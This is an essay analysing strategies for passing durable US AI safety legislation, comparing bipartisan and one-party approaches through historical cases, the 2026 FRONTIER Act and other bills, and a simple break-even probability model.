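Legislatures approved the British embryo rules and the state net neutrality laws, so a new minister or commissioner could not simply cancel them. In Britain and Washington state, the votes came from more than one party. In many states, legislatures did not vote on the hepatitis B requirements, but the requirements relied on a process that both parties already accepted for other vaccines.

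Britain's Act also separated the main principle from later decisions. Parliament set the 14-day limit and left individual licences to a regulator, so a dispute over one laboratory did not reopen the whole question. The FCC had to settle the main principle on its own, using a law that did not mention the modern internet, and each new majority could decide differently.

The more durable rules also took years to make. Six years passed between Warnock's report and the Act, and about ten between the first hepatitis B vaccine and the recommendation for all infants. By then, people could see what they were being asked to accept. AI developers release new models every few months, so a legislature that takes six years could be regulating systems nobody uses any more. A voluntary scheme can apply until a law passes, as it did in Britain, if companies comply with it.

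Several cases don't fit this pattern. The Dickey-Wicker amendment expires with each spending law, which should make it fragile, yet Congress has renewed it every year since 1996. To remove it, supporters of embryo research would have to win a fight over a bill that funds much of the government, and they have usually had more urgent priorities. Obama's stem cell order also lasted through the whole term of a hostile president, who could have revoked it by signing a new order.

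Virginia's HPV vaccine mandate fits Kahan's argument poorly because it survived despite its highly political origins. The state passed it in 2007 after Merck agreed to open a factory there. The lower house voted to repeal the mandate in 2012, but the state senate did not. The law let parents refuse fairly easily, so few families had a strong reason to demand its repeal, which may be why it survived.

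Agencies do not always divide by party. In 2008 the FCC's Republican chairman, Kevin Martin, joined two Democrats to rule against the cable company Comcast for interfering with file-sharing, while the other two Republicans dissented. Seven years later, the FCC split strictly by party on much the same question.

The route to a rule also depends partly on how divided politicians already are, so the route does not fully explain why a rule survives. British party leaders allowed free votes on embryo research when both main parties had members who would never have obeyed an instruction on how to vote. Obama and Bush acted alone when they could not get the law they wanted, or did not want the one Congress had passed.

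## Whether to work through one party, both or neither

When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft AI bill in June 2026, they wrote that policy for a technology like AI can "only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). By November Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and Trahan was rewriting the bill without Obernolte's agreement. Anyone who wants AI safety rules faces a similar choice between a weaker bill that may keep the other party's support and a stronger one that may lose it.

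### A sponsor from each party

Campaigners can look for a sponsor in each party and let each explain the bill to their own side. The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who described it quite differently in a press release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill would spare small companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

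The news site Transformer published a similar pair of essays on the 2028 election. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party could not wait until 2028 to act. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who co-chairs the new AI safety caucus, told his party that it could help America win the AI race safely.

The best evidence for this approach comes from *Non-Party Government*, in which the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee examined the votes on every law Congress enacted from 1973 to 2016. Recent laws had passed with nearly as much support from both parties as laws in the 1970s, although the parties had become far more united against each other. Curry and Lee also listed 254 goals that majority parties had set themselves over about 30 years. The majorities achieved only 10 (4 per cent) without help from the minority party's members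 and top leaders, according to Maryland Today.

Newer figures are similar. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* reports that 64 per cent of the important laws of the past decade had votes from most of the minority party, and 90 per cent of those enacted since 2012 had votes from at least a tenth of it.

An article from the Niskanen Center suggests why, quoting a veteran Republican aide who found it hard to know what would win over just eight Democrats rather than 30, because members tend to move in groups. A majority leader who needs a few more votes therefore usually ends up negotiating with the other party's leaders.

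A bill with sponsors from both parties can still win 60 votes in the Senate. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits for data centres and energy projects on federal land. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on November 20, with 14 Democrats and one independent in favour, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). But the bill makes building easier for the industry, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a requirement to test AI models.

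This evidence shows that a law usually needs votes from both parties, but most bills with sponsors from both parties still fail. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A bill with two sponsors may also be only as strong as the more reluctant sponsor will accept. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

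### A deal with the party in power

Before the midterms, Anton Leicht argued that safety advocates should make a deal with the tech right, which was then running most of Trump's AI policy. The advocates would accept federal preemption of state AI laws, and the tech right would accept federal rules on frontier safety. Dean Ball had proposed a trade of this kind, and Leicht endorsed it.

Leicht thought the tech right needed a deal more than it realised. Because it had no bloc of voters, it did best on subjects that few voters cared about. As AI began to affect jobs, electricity bills and children, it would have to fight other Republicans who had voters behind them. He doubted that Leading the Future's money could solve this. The crypto industry's super PAC had succeeded partly because politicians lost almost nothing by giving it what it wanted, whereas opposing AI companies might win them votes.

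Leicht warned that if safety advocates helped to bring down the tech right, populists who understood AI less well would probably replace it. He expected the populists to restrict AI exports and slow the technology's spread through the economy. He also expected them to agree more closely with Republicans in Congress, which would leave outsiders fewer disagreements to exploit.

Leicht also attributed David Sacks's attacks on safety advocates to their lack of Republican allies in the Senate, which let Sacks attack them without starting a fight inside his own party. If Leicht was right, even a few Republican champions would have made such attacks riskier.

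Events have supported only part of this argument. Sacks and Krishnan gave up their posts and Leading the Future's biggest general election bet failed, as Leicht's account of their weakness would predict. But influence passed to cabinet secretaries and then to Jay Clayton, rather than to populists. Safety advocates did not get their trade either. Trump acted against state laws by executive order in December 2025 and offered no safety law in return, and he had little reason to offer one when he could act without a deal.

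The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, came close to the deal Leicht wanted. Developers would have to accept audits and report incidents, and states could not add "new substantive obligations" in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). After the Democrats' victory, Trahan's party no longer needed to concede as much on preemption, so on November 19 she published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive.

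Another weakness of working through a governing party is that its national leaders can stop a bill from one of its own state legislators, as happened to Doug Fiefia in Utah. His 2026 bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a committee of the state House without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so the White House's opposition evidently did not ruin him with Republican voters.

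Some people on the left would rather the safety movement joined the Democrats. They argue that the left already distrusts large companies, and that a movement with the same distrust would have been less willing to help build the technology it fears. The Democrats will also have a majority in both chambers. But many people on the left worry mainly about jobs, deepfakes and billionaires, and some doubt that AI is as powerful as its makers claim. They might not spend much of a new majority's time on testing for rare catastrophes. And until January 2029, Democrats cannot make law without Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

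### Passing bills quietly

In 2021 Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias used the name "Secret Congress" for the many laws that both parties pass with little public attention. Without that attention, a party leader gains little by opposing the other side's bill, and voters get no signal from their party about which side to take. Some safety advocates want to pass technical AI bills this way and delay AI becoming a major campaign issue. They have in mind votes like the Senate's 1988 approval of the ozone treaty after two minutes of debate.

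Opponents of regulation can use the same method, as Republicans did when they put the moratorium on state AI laws into a long budget bill. Public attention then helped defeat the moratorium.

Public attention can also help the parties agree. In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the company's chip exports to China filled the news. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal strengthened a push in both parties for tighter export controls, and that Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Rivalry with China made that agreement easier, and a rule that restrains only American developers would lack that advantage.

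Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues against quiet methods in general. Safety researchers relied for years on private meetings with executives and policymakers, which the article says made both the left and the right suspicious of them. An earlier survey asked 17 prominent experts about the movement's mistakes, and insularity was one of the main complaints. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups with organised supporters will shape what it does.

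Leicht answers in the same article that a movement built around everybody's worries may drop the most serious risks from its demands. He also doubts that the measures that attract mass support, such as bans on data centres, make good policy. The November ballot measures partly support him, since towns across the country voted to restrict data centres, which does nothing to make developers test their models. But the public anger behind those votes also gave Republicans a reason to reconsider their opposition to AI rules, which private meetings had not done.

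It is too late to keep AI as a whole out of campaigns, but a single clause in a defence bill, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, could still pass with little notice. Its supporters would then have to defend it without much help from the public, because few people would know it existed.

### Staying out of other causes

Some people in the AI safety movement want its groups and leading figures to avoid subjects such as housing, immigration and the Middle East. They accept that AI safety is political, because it involves regulating rich companies and negotiating with rival governments. But they argue that publishing opinions on unrelated subjects puts off people who disagree, gains nothing for AI policy, and helps opponents describe safety rules as part of a left-wing or right-wing package.

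People who hold this view often point to climate activists, who took up many left-wing causes. That history supports the view only weakly, because the cost of climate policy, industry money and the choice of sponsors probably did more to divide the parties. In a more relevant experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people found a chatbot less persuasive after a warning that it was biased against their party. But the researchers told participants about the bias directly, and nobody seems to have tested how much damage a safety group does by giving its views on an unrelated issue such as housing.

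McCoy, by contrast, expects large protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and wants safety advocates to ally with people who care about those issues. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. A group that discusses only extinction may therefore have few allies when Congress decides what to put in a bill.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because surveillance and job losses from AI are AI issues. Alliances are harder, because a union that joins a campaign for AI testing may later expect help with a minimum wage bill, and a church group may expect help on abortion policy. A group that works only on AI can cooperate with both on testing and decline both requests, though its allies may then be less enthusiastic.

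Restraint has few drawbacks and is compatible with every other strategy described here, but it gives little protection against opponents who want to attach a party label anyway. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company during a dispute over military contract terms, not over its views on unrelated subjects.

### A break-even rule

Two numbers help to decide between a cross-party bill and a one-party bill: the chance that the bill passes, and the chance that the law survives if it does. Multiplying them gives the chance that the rule is still in force at the end of the period. The cross-party attempt is better when

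chance of passing (cross-party) × chance of surviving (cross-party) > chance of passing (one-party) × chance of surviving (one-party)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cross-party bill has a 0.3 chance of passing and a one-party bill has a 0.6 chance. In the earlier example, a rule had a 0.78 chance of surviving eight years if both parties accepted it and a 0.46 chance if only one did. The chance of passing and then surviving eight years is therefore 0.3 × 0.78 ≈ 0.23 for the cross-party bill and 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 0.28 for the one-party bill, so the one-party attempt is slightly better. The cross-party bill would be better if its chance of passing were above about 0.35.

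That threshold depends heavily on what the campaign is trying to achieve.

| What matters | Chance of passing the cross-party bill needs |
|---|---|
| The rule is in force after eight years | More than 0.35 |
| The rule is in force for as much of the eight years as possible | More than 0.52 |
| Only the next two years matter, and both laws would survive them equally well | More than 0.60 |
| The rule is in force after eight years, but the cross-party version does half as much good | More than 0.71 |

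The second row uses the averages from the earlier example, in which the shared rule stays in force for about 7.0 years and the one-party rule for about 6.1. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years should care mostly about which bill can pass soonest, while someone who expects them in the 2030s should care more about the next change of government.

The last row shows how much the strength of the law matters. A compromise that keeps incident reports but drops audits might do half as much good as the full bill, so it would need a much better chance of passing to be worth choosing. A weak federal law could even leave the public less safe than no federal law if it preempted stronger state rules. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary of frontier AI rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

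The rule also treats the choice as final, but a campaign can try one approach and then the other. If a failure does not hurt the next attempt and there is time for both, trying the cross-party bill first gives a 0.43 chance of having a law in force after eight years, compared with 0.37 for trying the one-party bill first. The cross-party bill should therefore go first, even though it is the worse choice for a single attempt. If the one-party bill went first and passed, the campaign would be left with the more fragile law.

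A failed attempt affects the next one. A one-party campaign could lead voters to associate testing with that party, which would make it harder for the other party's legislators to support a later compromise. The risk with a cross-party bill is that once Congress has passed something called an AI safety law, members may feel they have dealt with the subject and refuse to return to it for years.

Curry and Lee's record also suggests that 0.6 is a high estimate of a one-party bill's chance of passing. Their 4 per cent can't directly replace it, because it measures how many of all its goals the majority achieved alone, not how often it succeeded when it tried to act alone. But if the true chance were near 4 per cent, the cross-party bill would need only about a 2 per cent chance of passing.

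### The bills before the next Congress

Several AI safety proposals could return in January 2027.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties for developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Risk plans, independent audits, incident reports | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, rewritten | Trahan | As above, with wider incident reporting and new audits | Outline only |
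| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Government testing before release | Not passed |
| Cantwell's framework | Cantwell (Democrat) | Federal safety standards, audits before release, incident reports | Principles, not a bill |

The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the government would license independent auditing organisations to judge whether each of the largest developers had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk, rather than Congress writing technical standards into the law.

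The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would belong to Trump's appointee until 2029 and then to the next president's. Democrats who distrust the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, would have to decide whether to give it to him.

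Lau and colleagues report from Politico that Trahan's rewrite would add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. Trahan can then choose new co-sponsors as well as new text.

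Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the strictest of the bipartisan measures. In 2023 they published a plan to license developers of advanced models. Their 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test advanced systems before release, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part in the testing. Leicht dismissed such bills as self-promotion, because senators can propose them without expecting to carry them out. His doubt was reasonable, since Congress has passed neither proposal. But Hawley has continued to work with Democrats on AI, including on bills to make companies liable for harm, so his interest seems lasting.

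Maria Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn led the amendment against the moratorium, and Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Under her six-principle framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write enforceable safety standards, independent auditors would check models before release, and developers would report serious incidents. As chair she could turn the framework into a bill and schedule hearings on it, but she could not get it past a filibuster with Democratic votes alone.

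### What could become law in 2027

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Shakeel Hashim, 2026) appeared in Transformer on November 4, the day after the election. Hashim suspected that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. It would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and override fewer state laws. He argued that Democrats needed only four Republican senators, that Republicans would be readier to defy Trump after such a defeat, and that legislators would fear the AI industry's super PACs less.

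Hashim thought Trump might sign such a bill because he hates losing and might blame the advisers who had led him to defeat. AI companies were also softening their opposition to regulation, partly to prepare for a possible Democratic president. Hashim added that with Trump "nothing is certain".

Law firms read the same election more cautiously. The analysis in the National Law Review predicts that frontier safety bills will gain momentum, but says gridlock is a real possibility because of the veto, the filibuster, disagreements among Democrats and the approaching 2028 campaign. It says comprehensive legislation may not pass unless a major AI incident changes the politics, and that measures on children's online safety and chip export controls have the best odds. Crowell & Moring likewise calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

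Hashim's four Republican senators are plausible. Hawley has sponsored stricter bills than the FRONTIER Act, and John Thune and Ted Cruz were reportedly negotiating before the election over a bill to let the government block unsafe models. But most of the Republicans who lost will be gone by January, and the Republicans who remain have just kept their seats or did not have to run, so they may feel less pressure than Hashim expects. If the aide in the Niskanen article was right, Democrats may also have to bargain with Thune for a larger group of Republicans rather than recruit four individuals.

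The veto is the greater obstacle. In June the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and the accord Trump signed in September was voluntary. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto favours light rules. He writes for the Cato Institute, which wants light rules, but his reasoning holds whatever rules one prefers, because a president who can refuse to sign a bill has to get something he wants from it.

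Trump has mostly wanted preemption. Three weeks before the election, Blair Levin, a former Democratic official at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted a standoff in which Democrats would refuse to override state laws broadly and Trump would be unlikely to sign a bill that left them in place. On the same panel, Evan Swarztrauber, who had advised a Republican chairman of the commission, thought preemption limited to safety testing might be possible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act would make such a deal harder, unless she made it partly to have something to trade.

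A purely Democratic law has almost no chance before 2029, because reconciliation would avoid the filibuster but not the veto. The break-even rule therefore compares a cross-party bill now with a one-party bill later. Suppose Democrats have a 50 per cent chance of winning the presidency in 2028, a 60 per cent chance of also controlling both chambers if they do, and a 60 per cent chance of then passing a strong bill. Their overall chance of passing it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18 per cent. With the same survival figures as before, a cross-party attempt in 2027 would need only about an 11 per cent chance of passing to be the better choice.

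These chances are invented too, and a later law could be much stronger. If it did three times as much good, the threshold would rise to about 32 per cent. But the comparison leaves out the two years without any federal rule, which favour acting sooner. Democrats could still pass a stronger law in 2029, as long as the earlier one did not block state laws in the meantime or lead Congress to think the problem was solved.

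A House majority can act on AI safety without passing a law. House Democrats who are due to lead committees have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review. From January they will be able to issue subpoenas, which Trump cannot veto. WilmerHale expects them to ask how the government's AI testing centre has changed since it was renamed. Hearings could produce facts that help a later bill, or they could turn into a dispute over who was too close to the technology industry, which would make it harder to find four Republican votes.

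Democrats have also not settled who will handle AI. In October, Jeffries, the likely Speaker, would not rule out a special House panel, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction, as Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer has not said whether he would support a joint committee. A dispute over jurisdiction could use up the early months in which Hashim expects a bill to pass.

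Incident reporting looks like the easiest duty to agree on. It is in both versions of the FRONTIER Act and in Cantwell's framework, and Clayton's task force is considering it for the administration. His report is due around the start of February. If he recommends a mandatory system and Trump accepts, Republicans in Congress could support one without defying him, though the two parties would still have to decide whether states may require more.
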